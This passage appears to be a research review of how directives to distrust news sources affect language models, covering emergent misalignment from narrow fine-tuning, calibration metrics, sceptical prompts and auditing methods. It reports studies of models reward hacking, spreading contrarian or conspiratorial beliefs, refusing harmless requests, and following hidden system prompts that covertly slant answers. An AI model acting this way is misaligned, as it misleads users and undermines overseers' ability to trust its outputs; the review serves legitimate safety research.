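| A familiar kind of speaker | Reckless or malicious adviser | Sceptic, partisan or conspiracy theorist |
| Clear intent to harm | Often | Usually absent |
| Answers that are plainly wrong | Yes | Only when the dismissed report is true |
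| Range of subjects | Usually one | As wide as the news |

The best reason to expect less misalignment in the usual sense is that distrust training lacks harmful intent. The educational control also reduced misalignment in GPT-4o, although the results from harmless wrong answers show that intent to harm isn't necessary for misalignment. Distrust training also needn't contain anything false. For example, "This is a single report, so I would wait for a second" is a reasonable answer even if the report later proves correct.

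News reports cover many subjects, which is a reason to expect distrust of them to spread more. Nadaf found that dividing a fixed amount of bad data among four subjects caused more broad misalignment than a simple combination of their separate effects would explain. A thousand dismissals of news reports on medicine, crime, finance and science would do much less to tie the habit to any one subject.

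### The closest experiments

No published study appears to have fine-tuned a model to distrust a real class of sources and then measured its other beliefs. *Exploiting Novel GPT-4 APIs* (Pelrine, Taufeeque and colleagues, 2023) found that GPT-4 became less truthful about unfamiliar conspiracy topics after training on conspiracy theories, but did not measure the model's beliefs about other matters.

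The nearest test is in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat, 2026), which fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 100 questions about food safety. One set of answers was pseudoscientific and often dismissed official advice. For example, one answer called the usual danger range for food temperatures "more flexible than we're told" and recommended trusting one's senses over a thermometer. Another set was accurate but used the tone of a wellness magazine. A judge model then scored answers on other subjects from 0 (scientific) to 1 (credulous).

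| Subject of the test questions | Change after accurate answers in a wellness tone | Change after pseudoscientific answers |
|---|---|---|
| Health | +0.48 | +0.88 |
| Science | +0.24 | +0.91 |
| History | +0.38 | +0.87 |
| Weather | +0.41 | +0.86 |
| Control questions | +0.27 | +0.59 |

The pseudoscience model tended to endorse any claim framed as a challenge to the mainstream, whether from the left or the right. When users expressed dangerous delusions, its score for pushing back fell from 0.74 to 0.10. Even training on accurate answers written in a wellness tone lowered that score to 0.58.

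This looks very much like contrarianism spreading from a narrow subject, but the training data combined distrust of experts with plain falsehoods, so either could be responsible. The pseudoscience model also lost 16.2 points on a mathematics test, which suggests more general damage. Scores on the control questions should hardly have changed, but they shifted a lot, so the judge may have been responding partly to the tone of the answers, not only the beliefs in them.

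The same study trained models on 200 right-leaning or left-leaning answers about economics, all factually defensible. The models' answers also shifted the same way on other subjects, such as criminal justice and the environment. The right-leaning model engaged with racial pseudoscience when the question sounded academic but resisted conspiracy theories. It seems to have learned the outlook of a certain kind of academic economist rather than a general rejection of established views. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Mitigating Political Stance Cross-topic Generalization in Large Language Models*, also found that political fine-tuning on one topic affects a model's positions on unrelated ones.

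In *Social Priors*, Kumar, Eilender and Anderson (2026) trained a model to distrust a class of people rather than a class of sources. They fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on invented articles and reports that described users of AI chatbots as mostly exploitative. Other copies learned that users mostly wanted to help others, advance their own careers or finish a task. The model trained on exploitative users attributed bad intentions to 78% of ordinary requests, compared with at most 2% for the others. It also reported less trust in people in general and judged the world to be less safe and less good.

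The distrust did not become a general reluctance to take risks, however. In a game where the model could send money to another player and might get some back, the distrustful model sent an average of $0.08 to a person with a record of exploiting others, but $7.19 to a random device with the same record. The distrust was strongest towards the group in the documents and weaker towards similar groups. The model also sent less to chatbot users than to other people when both had good records. A model trained to distrust newspapers might likewise distrust broadcasters less, and regulators less still, but sending money is quite different from believing a report.

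A model can also learn a belief that its training examples never state. *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them* (2026) found that models trained on people's reactions to events became more likely to choose the beliefs about the self that would explain those reactions. By analogy, a model trained on weary remarks about the morning papers might learn that journalists lie, even if that claim never appears in the remarks.

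### The missing experiment

A direct test would train copies of one model on the same newspaper reports and questions, with answers that differ only in their use of the reports.

| Training answers | What the comparison would show |
|---|---|
| Reject every report as dishonest | The full effect of blanket distrust |
| Decline to use any report for licensing reasons | The effect of ignoring newspapers without accusing them |
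| Reject inaccurate reports and accept accurate ones | The effect of distrust based on a record of errors |
| Accept every report | The effect of fine-tuning on news at all |

The researchers would then ask the copies about subjects unrelated to newspapers, without a system prompt. The test could usefully include the conspiracy statements that Corso and colleagues sorted into five themes, along with factual questions about medicine, history and official statistics. If only the first copy became more conspiratorial, the accusation of dishonesty would be the likely cause. If the licensing copy changed just as much, the cause would more likely be the habit of setting reports aside.

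A second comparison could vary how many of the rejected reports the model already knows to be true. If Villegas-Suarez and colleagues are right, rejecting well-known facts should cause more misalignment than rejecting reports the model has no opinion about. The choice of questions could also help separate the persona explanation from the similarity explanation. A quiz about the history of printing is close to the training data but has little to do with suspicion, while a question about vaccine safety is less similar to that data but fits a suspicious speaker.

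The experiment would need several random seeds and at least one very large model. With a single seed, three of Schreiber and Goldstein's models could have appeared safe or misaligned, depending on the seed.

### Remedies during training

The educational control suggests explaining the purpose of the data in the training prompt. Inoculation prompting does this by requesting the unwanted behaviour during training, for example "give insecure code in this exercise". Because the request explains the bad answers, training is less likely to give the model a persona that would produce them unasked. Schreiber and Goldstein cite a result in which this lowered misalignment in GPT-4.1-mini from about 20% to about 3%, though suitable prompts could still bring much of it back. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues note that nobody has tested the method on false but harmless data.

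Inoculation suits distrust training poorly in one respect, because the developer wants the model to keep ignoring newspapers after training. If the model does so only when given the training prompt, the developer has to keep using that prompt and gains little over an ordinary system prompt. A neutral reason in the training prompt, such as the lack of a licence to quote newspapers, could be a better compromise.

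Zhao and colleagues limit how far a lesson spreads by penalising changes to a reference persona during training. In experiments on reward hacking, where a model passes visible tests without properly solving the problem, the penalty cut the rate of hacking from 42–55% to at most 0.2% under every prompt they tested, and the models still became more accurate. The method seems promising for distrust, since a developer could include the model's ordinary treatment of courts, regulators and scientists in what the penalty protects.

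Mixing in unrelated data is simpler but less reliable. When Graham and colleagues added an equal amount of general assistant data, the left-leaning economics model kept about half of its shift and still differed significantly in all ten categories, while the right-leaning model differed significantly in only two. Zhang, Yang and colleagues identified internal units that affect political positions across many topics and inhibited them during fine-tuning, which reduced the spread by 20% on average.

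*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* reports that fine-tuning on a small amount of harmless data, even on an unrelated subject, can also reverse misalignment. But Villegas-Suarez and colleagues cite work in which later harmless training only hid the misalignment from general tests, and it returned when a prompt resembled the data that caused it. A repaired model might seem normal in most conversations but become suspicious again when a user pastes in a newspaper article. Earlier training on good behavior may not protect a model either. In *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), models that had seen extra examples of well-behaved AI in pretraining still became misaligned after fine-tuning on bad advice.

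Developers can't rely on ordinary filters to find risky training data. Llama Guard, a safety classifier, flagged at most 2.2% of any false-fact dataset used by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues. A more useful check is to put a few training examples in a prompt and ask the unmodified model about other subjects. Graham and colleagues found that this usually showed which way fine-tuning would shift the model, though fine-tuning shifted it further. The check can still miss problems, because fine-tuning sometimes caused large shifts on subjects where the prompt had caused none.

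## What blanket distrust does to accuracy and calibration

A model prompted or trained to distrust sources may accept fewer false claims because it has become better at telling true claims from false ones, or because it has become more sceptical of everything. A test containing only false claims can't distinguish these explanations. Researchers need to include true claims as well, and to score the model's confidence along with its answers.

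### Scoring confidence

Suppose a model answers 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones. It gets 45 of the easy ones and 30 of the hard ones right, so its overall accuracy is 75%. Several measures can then score the confidence it states. The Brier score is the average squared distance between confidence and outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

Brier score = average of (confidence − outcome)²

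Expected calibration error, or ECE, groups the answers into bands by confidence, usually ten, and compares each band's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = sum over bands of (share of answers in the band × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Lower is better for both. A third measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that confidence does not help find the errors. The table shows scores for four ways of assigning confidence to the same 100 answers.

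| Stated confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC | Average confidence minus accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on easy questions, 60% on hard ones | 0 | 0.165 | 0.70 | 0 |
| 75% on everything | 0 | 0.188 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 60% on everything | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.50 | −15 points |
| 90% on everything | 0.15 | 0.210 | 0.50 | +15 points |

A model that is 75% confident in everything has a perfect ECE, although its confidence doesn't show which answers need checking. The last two rows matter most for distrust directives. A model that doubts everything and a model that is too sure of everything can have the same ECE and Brier score, and only the signed gap in the last column distinguishes them.

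### Discernment and willingness to accept

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people detect faint signals, does the same job for acceptance. It needs two rates: H, the share of true claims that the model accepts, and F, the share of false claims that it accepts. Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity or Criterion?*, give the standard formulas:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

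c = −½ × (z(H) + z(F))

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 80% becomes 0.84 and 5% becomes −1.64. The first measure, d′ (pronounced "d-prime"), is discernment. The criterion, c, describes willingness to accept claims, and a positive value means reluctance. The formulas assume that the evidence for true and false claims follows two normal curves of equal width, which is only an approximation.

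Suppose a model accepts 80% of true claims and 20% of false ones before it receives a directive. The table shows three changes that could follow.

| Model | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the directive | 80% | 20% | 1.68 | 0 |
| More sceptical of everything | 50% | 5% | 1.64 | 0.82 |
| Better at spotting falsehoods | 80% | 5% | 2.49 | 0.40 |
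| Contrarian | 40% | 60% | −0.51 | 0 |

In the second row, the model accepts three quarters fewer false claims, but its discernment has hardly changed. It also rejects true claims that it would have accepted before, amounting to 30% of all the true claims it was given. By contrast, contrarianism lowers discernment through reversal and can even make d′ negative.

Whether general scepticism helps depends on how many of the claims are true. The sceptical model in the table is more accurate than the original only when fewer than a third of claims are true. If 95% are true, as in the earlier example of a person's news reading, accuracy falls from 80% to 52%. The directive could still look successful to its developer, because nobody sees the true claims the model rejects and the claims it accepts are more often true. When half of all claims are true, the share of accepted claims that are true rises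 from 80% to 91%.

*GeoContext* (2026), a study of whether models can verify where a photograph was taken, gives the extreme case of a model that answers "no" to everything. Such a model is right about every false claim but cannot distinguish false claims from true ones.

Dong and colleagues showed that the criterion can move by itself in a language model. They asked 44 open models whether using a tool would improve a situation, such as a humidifier in a very dry room. They then made some models readier to say yes by adding a direction to their internal activity, and trained copies to behave the same way without the added direction. Discernment did not change significantly. Accuracy rose on tests where a model had been too reluctant to say yes and fell where it had been too ready. The questions were about actions, not news, but a distrust directive could plausibly shift the criterion the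 opposite way.

When Dong and colleagues reversed the question, for example by asking whether using the tool was a mistake, they also found that a preference for the word "no" explained most of the apparent caution in four of 16 models. A test of distrust should therefore ask both whether a claim is true and whether it is false.

### What sceptical instructions do

The most detailed test of a sceptical instruction comes from medicine. In *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026) took 203 questions about whether a treatment works better than an alternative, along with the clinical trials that answer them. They created 809 altered items by replacing the real treatment throughout with a nonsense word, an unrelated medical treatment, an everyday object or a poison. In one altered trial, patients with HIV received a "ladder" in place of same-day treatment.

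Nine models, including GPT-5-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash, answered "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain" under several prompts:

- **No evidence.** The model saw only the question.
- **Evidence.** The model also saw the trials.
- **Evidence with a sceptical stance.** The prompt added instructions to question whether the articles were valid and plausible, and to lean towards "uncertain" if they seemed weak.
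- **Evidence with an expert role.** The prompt described the model as an experienced clinician and reviewer.

Without evidence, the models fairly often answered "uncertain" about the altered treatments. Once they saw the trials, they mostly gave the answer the trials supported, whether the treatment was a drug or a bowling ball. The expert role made no difference.

The sceptical prompt produced more "uncertain" answers than the other prompts with evidence, but did little to focus them on the absurd trials. Under this prompt, replacing a real treatment with an altered one raised each model's rate of "uncertain" by less than 13 percentage points on average. In the models whose probabilities Mo and colleagues could read, the median probability of the chosen answer stayed above 90%. The prompt seems to have shifted the models' criterion for answering "uncertain" more than it improved their discernment,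 although the study did not calculate either.

Some models took the strange word for a placeholder, which is a sensible guess when the rest of a trial report is genuine. But the result gives reason to doubt that telling a model to "be sceptical" will make it examine its sources. Even an explicit warning from another model that the evidence was implausible or dangerous raised uncertainty only slightly in the two models that received it.

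An instruction can reduce one kind of influence on a model while leaving it responsive to evidence. *SWAYed by False Premises* (2026) tested a reasoning prompt designed to stop models from agreeing with whatever a question presupposes. When the researchers added real arguments to questions such as whether the United States should continue fracking, supporting evidence still raised the models' agreement and opposing evidence still lowered it. A distrust directive should have to pass the same test, so that good evidence from a newspaper can still move the model towards a claim or away from it.

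### Warnings tested only on falsehoods

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) make a stronger case for suspicion in *The Facade of Truth*. They had one model write false claims and fabricate evidence for them, such as expert statements and leaked reports. A second model looked for weaknesses in the evidence, and a third rewrote it to remove them. Across the 4,800 claims, this evidence raised the tested models' belief by 93% on average. On the subtlest claims, GPT-5's average belief rose from 1.94 to 3.91 on a five-point scale after three rounds of rewriting. The unpolished first drafts had lowered it slightly, to 1.72, so a clumsy argument for a claim can lower a model's belief in it.

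The researchers then preceded the evidence with a warning in which another model described its deceptive intent. This cut belief in the false claims by 8.4% to 40.9%, depending on the models involved. However, the main results include no true claims with honest evidence, so the warnings might have lowered belief in those just as much.

The check on whether a model can detect deceptive intent has the same weakness. GPT-5 recognised about 99% of the fabricated evidence as supporting its claim, but honest evidence does too. A model warned to treat support as a sign of manipulation would therefore distrust any good argument.

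High confidence beforehand doesn't protect a model from misleading text either. In *Illusions of Confidence?*, Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) selected 995 questions that one Qwen model had answered correctly in all 30 attempts. Its accuracy on those questions fell to 33.8% when they added misleading context. The losses were usually much smaller in their later tests, which used different kinds of interference.

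Those tests varied what misled the model. Sometimes other AI agents gave the wrong answer before the model replied, and sometimes the wrong answer came in a document whose source ranged from a friend to an academic paper or a famous news outlet. More authoritative sources tended to mislead the model more. This supports distrust, since a model that defers to a famous newspaper will repeat its mistakes. But the sources in these tests were always misleading, so a model that ignored them all would have done best.

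Two other findings from Xu and colleagues count against removing a whole class of sources. The model was noticeably more accurate when one other agent gave the right answer than when all of them were wrong. If the press is the only source contradicting a false story, a model told to ignore the press loses that benefit. The model was also harder to mislead about a fact when it reliably knew related facts. When agents misled it, it kept 82% accuracy on roughly the best-supported third of its answers, compared with 71% on the least-supported. A distrust directive is therefore likely to do more harm on obscure or recent subjects.

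Asking the models to reconsider their answers in a second turn reduced the damage in nearly every setting, but asking them to reason step by step sometimes made it worse.

### When a model checks only one side

A model can also be sceptical of one kind of claim while trusting the opposite kind. Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, measured this in models that look for security holes in code. The models saw a function along with notes from an analysis program. The researchers had falsified some of the notes, either to report a safety check that was missing (a false assurance) or to report that a check was missing when it was there (a false alarm).

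False assurances lowered the detection of real security holes by up to 19 percentage points, compared with true notes about the same operations. False alarms did not significantly lower accuracy in any of the 11 model configurations. They raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 67% to 79%, because the model searched for the supposedly missing check and found it. It disputed 80% of false alarms but only 28% of false assurances.

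Liu and Gao then asked deepseek-chat to check every note. It refuted 76% of the individual false assurances and 79% of the false alarms, so it could detect both kinds about equally well. The difference in its audits came mainly from which notes it checked. Most of the other models showed the same pattern, but Qwen-plus disputed false assurances at least as often as false alarms.

Shahriar and colleagues, whom Liu and Gao cite, concluded that cues such as a previous verdict mainly change how willing a model is to flag code. Such a shift in the criterion would move verdicts about equally in both directions. Uneven checking moves them unequally because its effect depends on the content of the evidence.

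A source distrust directive could create the same imbalance by making a model check newspapers but not other sources. This biases its conclusions even if every check is sound. Suppose 20 newspaper reports say that a minister did not take a bribe, 20 reports on other websites say that the minister did, and six reports on each side contain a serious error.

| What the model checks | Reports against the bribe | Reports for the bribe |
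|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 20 |
| Both sides | 14 | 14 |
| Only the newspapers | 14 | 20 |

Checking only the newspapers correctly removes six bad reports, but leaves six more reports supporting the bribe claim than opposing it. If the reports are independent and each has a likelihood ratio of 1.2 in favour of its claim, the extra six multiply the odds of a bribe by about 3. This would move a model from 50% to 75%, even if it judged every newspaper report correctly, because it counted unchecked website reports as if they had passed a check. A careful reasoner could avoid this bias by assuming that the websites have a similar error rate and giving their reports less weight.

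Instructions did not reliably fix uneven checking. Rewording assurances as claims to verify raised deepseek-chat's accuracy under false assurances by 18 points on one set of functions, but only by a non-significant 7 or 8 points on another. Removing all the assurances, which is the study's closest match to ignoring a class of sources, gave no protection and lowered detection by 10 points when the assurances were true.

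Checking each note in a separate step worked better. The model was then shown the confirmed notes, along with the refuted ones marked as contradicted by the code. In a test that Liu and Gao planned in advance, this raised deepseek-chat's accuracy from 54% to 66% when the notes gave false assurances, without lowering it when the notes were true. Qwen-plus's 6-point gain was not significant. In earlier trials, hiding the refuted notes had helped about half as much as showing them. This suggests that showing a model a newspaper's error may work better than removing the newspaper from a news chatbot's sources.

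### Confidence when sources conflict or disappear

A model should usually be less sure of its answer after reading two documents that conflict than after reading two that agree. *When Evidence Conflicts* (Han, Lan and Kilicoglu, 2026) tested this with 920 yes-or-no health questions, each with one web page that supported the right answer and one that contradicted it. The table gives averages for six open models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

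| Documents in the prompt | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 82.4% | 0.151 | 0.157 | 0.665 |
| Correct only | 91.6% | 0.057 | 0.068 | 0.813 |
| Incorrect only | 42.5% | 0.456 | 0.474 | 0.477 |
| Both, correct one first | 82.5% | 0.084 | 0.134 | 0.754 |
| Both, incorrect one first | 71.4% | 0.168 | 0.230 | 0.654 |

The rows with one document show what a perfectly obeyed distrust directive could do. Removing the incorrect page raises accuracy to 91.6% and average confidence by 5 or 6 points. Removing the correct page lowers accuracy to 42.5% but changes average confidence by less than one point, so confidence barely reflects the loss of the better source. In that case, even answering only the quarter of questions on which the models were most confident did not help.

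These figures probably overstate the danger for an ordinary chatbot, because the prompts told the models to answer from the documents and allowed only "yes" or "no". Swapping the order of the two pages also changed 18.6% of the answers on average, so an experiment on distrust has to keep document order fixed or vary it evenly.

Models' stated confidence has similar problems. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *NOVA*, asked four small open models for an answer and a percentage for their confidence in it. When the models had documents from an ordinary search, each one's expected calibration error (ECE) averaged above 0.4 across four sets of questions. In two of the models, which were examined more closely, adding passages that contradicted a correct one barely changed confidence, and adding irrelevant passages raised it.

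One proposed rule is that a model should fall back on its own knowledge when retrieved passages contradict one another. Fine-tuning on about 2,000 examples that followed this and related rules improved calibration. However, the model's own knowledge is a weak fallback for recent news.

Removing a class of sources can leave a model overconfident. If newspapers were the only documents that disputed a rumour, the remaining documents all agree, and the model may become too confident in what they say. It may also be unable to tell that it is missing information. *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) compared three sets of medical questions. Retrieved documents helped most on the hardest set, raising accuracy from 14.8% to 26.0%. On that set, the model's confidence without documents had an AUROC of 0.506, so it was almost useless for identifying which answers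 needed retrieval.

Confidence can also end up too low. When a directive removes the main evidence for a true claim, a model should become less sure, but it may overreact and doubt things it still has good reason to believe. *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment* (2026) found models rejecting valid claims about cause and effect, a version of this problem it calls the "Skepticism Trap". On the paper's questions about what would have happened in other circumstances, GPT-5.2 scored 55 points below the much older GPT-4 Turbo because it tended to hedge.

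Good evidence often allows a model to express the right amount of doubt. *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration* (2025) tested whether Gemini 2.5 Pro could assign scientific claims to the correct level of confidence. The model succeeded 48.7% of the time by itself and 89.3% with evidence from a web search. A directive that blocked the useful search results could erase much of that gain.

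To tell whether a directive has left a model too sure or too doubtful, researchers need to compare the change in its confidence with the change in its accuracy. Suppose a model starts out 80% accurate and 80% confident, and then loses access to newspapers. If its accuracy falls more than its confidence, it has become too sure, and if its confidence falls more, it has become too doubtful.

| What happens | Accuracy | Average confidence | Confidence minus accuracy |
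|---|---|---|---|
| It no longer sees disagreement | 70% | 85% | +15 points |
| It adjusts correctly to having less evidence | 70% | 70% | 0 |
| It overreacts to having less evidence | 78% | 63% | −15 points |

Confidence should fall in the middle row, so we can't tell from confidence alone whether the directive did harm. ECE alone is also not enough to distinguish the top row from the bottom row.

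An average can hide overconfidence and excess doubt when a model shows both. If a model is 15 points too confident on half the questions and 15 points too doubtful on the other half, the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy is zero. Researchers should therefore report the gap separately for questions on which newspapers contradicted the other sources, where overconfidence is most likely, and for questions on which newspapers were the main source, where excess doubt is most likely.

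## How to audit a model's epistemic habits

Companies seldom announce that they have told a model to distrust a class of sources, so outsiders usually have to infer it from the model's answers. Researchers have several methods for doing this, but most were designed for other purposes, and only some can detect spillover into the model's wider reasoning.

| Method | What it can detect | What it leaves open |
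|---|---|---|
| Change detection | A shift in a model's answers between two dates | What kind of shift it was, and whether it matters |
| Questionnaires | How a model describes its own views | How it answers ordinary questions |
| Scripted users | How a product responds to a certain kind of user | Which part of the product is responsible |
| Trait coding | Conspiratorial patterns in the wording of an answer | Whether the answer is true |
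| Spillover tests | A change on a subject that the prompt or user did not raise | The cause, unless the test has suitable controls |

### Detecting that something changed

A statistical test can detect a shift in a model's answers even if the auditor knows nothing about its prompt. In *Don't Change My View*, Kröger and Barkett adapted a test that Levin and colleagues had designed to catch unauthorised copies of a company's system prompt. It has six steps:

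1. **Sample.** The auditor puts the same open questions to the model on two dates and collects several answers to each.
2. **Embed.** Another model turns every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. **Average.** The auditor averages the lists from each date, which leaves one list, A, for the earlier date and one, B, for the later.
4. **Compare.** The auditor calculates how closely A and B point in the same direction.
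5. **Shuffle.** For each question, the auditor pools the answers from both dates, deals them at random into two new batches and repeats the comparison. This happens many times.
6. **Decide.** The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a similarity as low as the real one, or lower. If it is below 5%, the auditor reports a change.

The comparison in step 4 uses cosine similarity, which is 1 when the two lists point in exactly the same direction:

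cosine similarity = (A · B) ÷ (length of A × length of B)

Suppose the real similarity is 0.94, and only 8 of 1,000 shuffles give 0.94 or less. The p-value is 0.008, so the difference between the dates is unlikely to be chance.

Kröger and Barkett tried this on system prompts that made a model believe in a conspiracy theory, such as that Barack Obama planted a spy in Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. The prompts told the model to let its values guide its answers without mentioning them. The five test questions were about politics in general. For each of three models, the test correctly classified 98% to 100% of about 100 pairs of prompts, including pairs in which the prompt had not changed. It also classified all 50 trials with the much longer Grok 4 prompt correctly, although every trial with a changed prompt used the same rewritten version, which gave the model a conservative Christian outlook.

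A hidden belief can therefore alter answers to questions that don't mention it. But these prompts asked for that influence, so the result doesn't show that a line about the media would have the same effect. The test also measures only how much the answers changed. More suspicion, longer sentences and a friendlier tone can all lower the similarity, and Levin and colleagues found that even typing errors in a system prompt could trigger a detection. Kröger and Barkett tested only changes to system prompts, so it is less clear how well the method detects changes in training or search.

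Repeated checks also produce false alarms. An auditor who runs the test every week at the 5% level should expect two or three a year from a model that never changes. *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) addresses this with a sequential method, which adds up evidence over time and lets the auditor stop at any point.

Cheaper tests make continuous monitoring more practical. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) uses "border inputs", which are prompts for which two or more next tokens are almost equally likely. A tiny change in the model can change which of these tokens it outputs. The method needs only the model's output and costs about a thirtieth as much as the next best method with the same access.

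Changes appear to be common. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses through which programmers reach hosted models, over more than four months. The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. Two providers told them they could not share details, and one of the two said it made changes regularly. A suspected change is therefore weak evidence of a new distrust directive, but a good reason to run a more informative audit.

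### Whether questionnaires predict conduct

A questionnaire is the easiest way to ask about a model's outlook. Corso and colleagues used conspiracy questionnaires to see whether models reproduce human patterns of belief, and said they did not aim to measure genuine psychological traits. An auditor wants to know whether a model's answers to the same questions predict its reasoning elsewhere, for example whether a model that agrees that nothing happens by accident will blame a train crash on a plot.

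*Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested how well 11 models' descriptions of themselves predicted their behaviour. For example, a model rated how carefully it intended to play a card game and then played it. When the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation, the average correlation was 0.40 for risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, similar to results for people (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Answers to questions about broad personality traits predicted almost nothing about behaviour.

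Much of the link between the models' questionnaire answers and their behaviour disappeared when the researchers moved the questionnaire to a separate conversation. The correlation fell from 0.47 to −0.07 for sycophancy, but only from 0.67 to 0.53 for honesty. Only two of the 11 models kept a clearly positive correlation overall. The models' sycophantic behaviour changed when the questionnaire was no longer in the conversation, so the questionnaire had partly caused the behaviour it seemed to predict. An auditor who asks a model whether it trusts newspapers should therefore test its use of newspapers in a separate conversation.

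Models' self-descriptions can also be a poor guide to their behavior when the questionnaire is written for chatbots rather than people. For *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about habits specific to chatbots, such as refusing harmless requests or adding unnecessary disclaimers. Each model answered every item 30 times, and 151 people rated samples of the models' ordinary answers. The average correlation between the models' self-descriptions and the human ratings was 0.09. It was 0.40 for wordiness but −0.14 for caution, even though caution was the trait that people rated most reliably.

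Contreras also compared the self-descriptions with ratings by other language models. On a trait close to general helpfulness, the self-descriptions correlated at 0.53 with the model judges' ratings and at 0.18 with the human raters'. The difference was barely statistically significant, but it is a reason not to validate a questionnaire with model judges alone.

Neither study measured conspiratorial reasoning, which might be more stable than sycophancy. For now, a questionnaire is a reasonable way to choose which models to examine more closely, but an auditor who wants to know how a model treats claims about vaccines or elections has to test it on such claims.

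### Scripted users

In a scripted-user audit, researchers write the messages of an imaginary user and send them to several products. For *Just Asking Questions*, FitzGerald, Riedlinger and colleagues (2025) wrote questions for a "casually curious" person who has heard about a conspiracy theory and wants to know more. The questions covered nine theories, five long established and four about recent news. Some were neutral, such as why people think the attempt to assassinate Trump was staged. Others assumed the theory was true, such as "Why did the CIA kill JFK?"

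In November 2024, the researchers tested seven chatbots, all now far out of date, counting Grok-2 Mini's "Fun Mode" as a separate chatbot. They coded every answer for ten features, including whether it countered the theory with facts, presented both sides as equal, pointed to reliable sources or encouraged the user to look further into the theory. Two coders independently coded a tenth of the answers. Their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha (1 is perfect, 0 is chance), was above 0.8 for seven of the ten features and lowest, at 0.65, for whether the chatbot expressed disapproval.

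Perplexity was the most consistent at countering conspiracy theories and citing reliable sources. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a stock refusal to 36 questions, mostly on politics. Grok's Fun Mode often presented both sides as equal, and in one answer about the September 11 attacks it listed websites that promote the "inside job" theory. All the chatbots were more willing to entertain theories about the Kennedy assassination than other theories. They gave a factual counter to 78% of questions that assumed a theory was true and 73% of neutral questions.

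The main strength of this method is that it tests the finished product as users meet it. It cannot show why Grok's answers differed, because the chatbots used different models, prompts and search tools. FitzGerald and colleagues also asked only single questions, while a user who believes a theory might keep pressing the chatbot.

Two other features would distort an audit of distrust. The codebook counts respected news outlets as reliable sources, so a model that obeyed a directive to avoid newspapers would score worse without becoming any more conspiratorial. The questions also cover only conspiracy theories, so a model that rejected every claim would score very well. An auditor could detect this by adding questions about real conspiracies, such as a price-fixing cartel proven in court.

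### Coding the reasoning

An auditor can check for conspiratorial reasoning by coding the reasoning itself, since a model can reason this way and still reach the right conclusion, or reach a wrong one through an ordinary mistake. *ConspirED* applies CONSPIR, a scheme that cognitive scientists developed for teachers and fact-checkers. The original scheme has seven traits, but *ConspirED* merges two that could not be reliably distinguished in text. The table applies the resulting six to invented answers about a rise in measles cases.

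| Trait | Example in an answer |
|---|---|
| Contradictory ideas | "There are no cases, and the ministry spread them on purpose." |
| Overriding suspicion | "Nothing in the official count can be believed." |
| Nefarious intent | "They raised the figure to sell vaccines." |
| Persecuted victim | "Those of us who see the truth are being silenced." |
| Immunity to evidence | "The hospital records match because the hospitals are involved." |
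| Reinterpreting randomness | "The website failed that same day, which was no accident." |

Trained annotators find these traits hard to identify. Two of them marked passages in articles from conspiracy websites, and their agreement on where the passages were and which traits they contained was 0.57, where 1 is perfect. Llama 3.1 70B did worse than the annotators. With short extracts, it scored about 43 out of 100 on a measure that rewards finding every trait and penalises wrong labels, while the annotators scored 62.

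A more serious limitation for an audit is that every extract in the dataset contains at least one trait. A classifier trained only on these extracts may label ordinary answers as conspiratorial, and nobody can estimate from this data how often that would happen. An auditor should therefore test any automatic coder on ordinary answers before using it. Human coders should not know which directive the model received.

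Overriding suspicion needs special care, because a model told to distrust an official body, such as the health ministry, can show something close to it just by following instructions. Nefarious intent and immunity to evidence are better signs of a wider change, since distrusting a source doesn't require either.

In the same study, the researchers tested whether models will pass on conspiratorial reasoning by asking six of them to make texts sound more journalistic. On average, the models complied without resistance for 40.3% of the conspiratorial extracts, compared with 19.7% of false claims on similar topics from a fact-checking dataset. The researchers attribute the gap to conspiratorial framing. Some of it could also come from the form of the texts, because models may be less likely to refuse a longer passage of argument than a single claim that fact-checkers have already rejected.

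### Testing a subject that nobody raised

Timoneda (2026), in *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants*, directly tested spillover from a user's political identity rather than from distrust of a source. Scripted users held 7,500 conversations with six systems, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Grok 4.3. In the conversations about abortion, the user gradually revealed a randomly assigned position, from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, then asked whether abortion should be legal and pressed twice for a direct answer. Near the end, the user changed the subject and asked whether people should have free access to guns.

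Only Grok's answers on guns matched the political identity that the user had revealed when discussing abortion. On a scale from 0 (free access) to 10 (strict control), its answers averaged 3.1 for strongly conservative users and between 4.5 and 5.3 for everyone else. It gave a one-word "Yes" to free access in 35% of its answers to strongly conservative users and never to a liberal one. These figures exclude the 63% of cases in which Grok declined to take a position.

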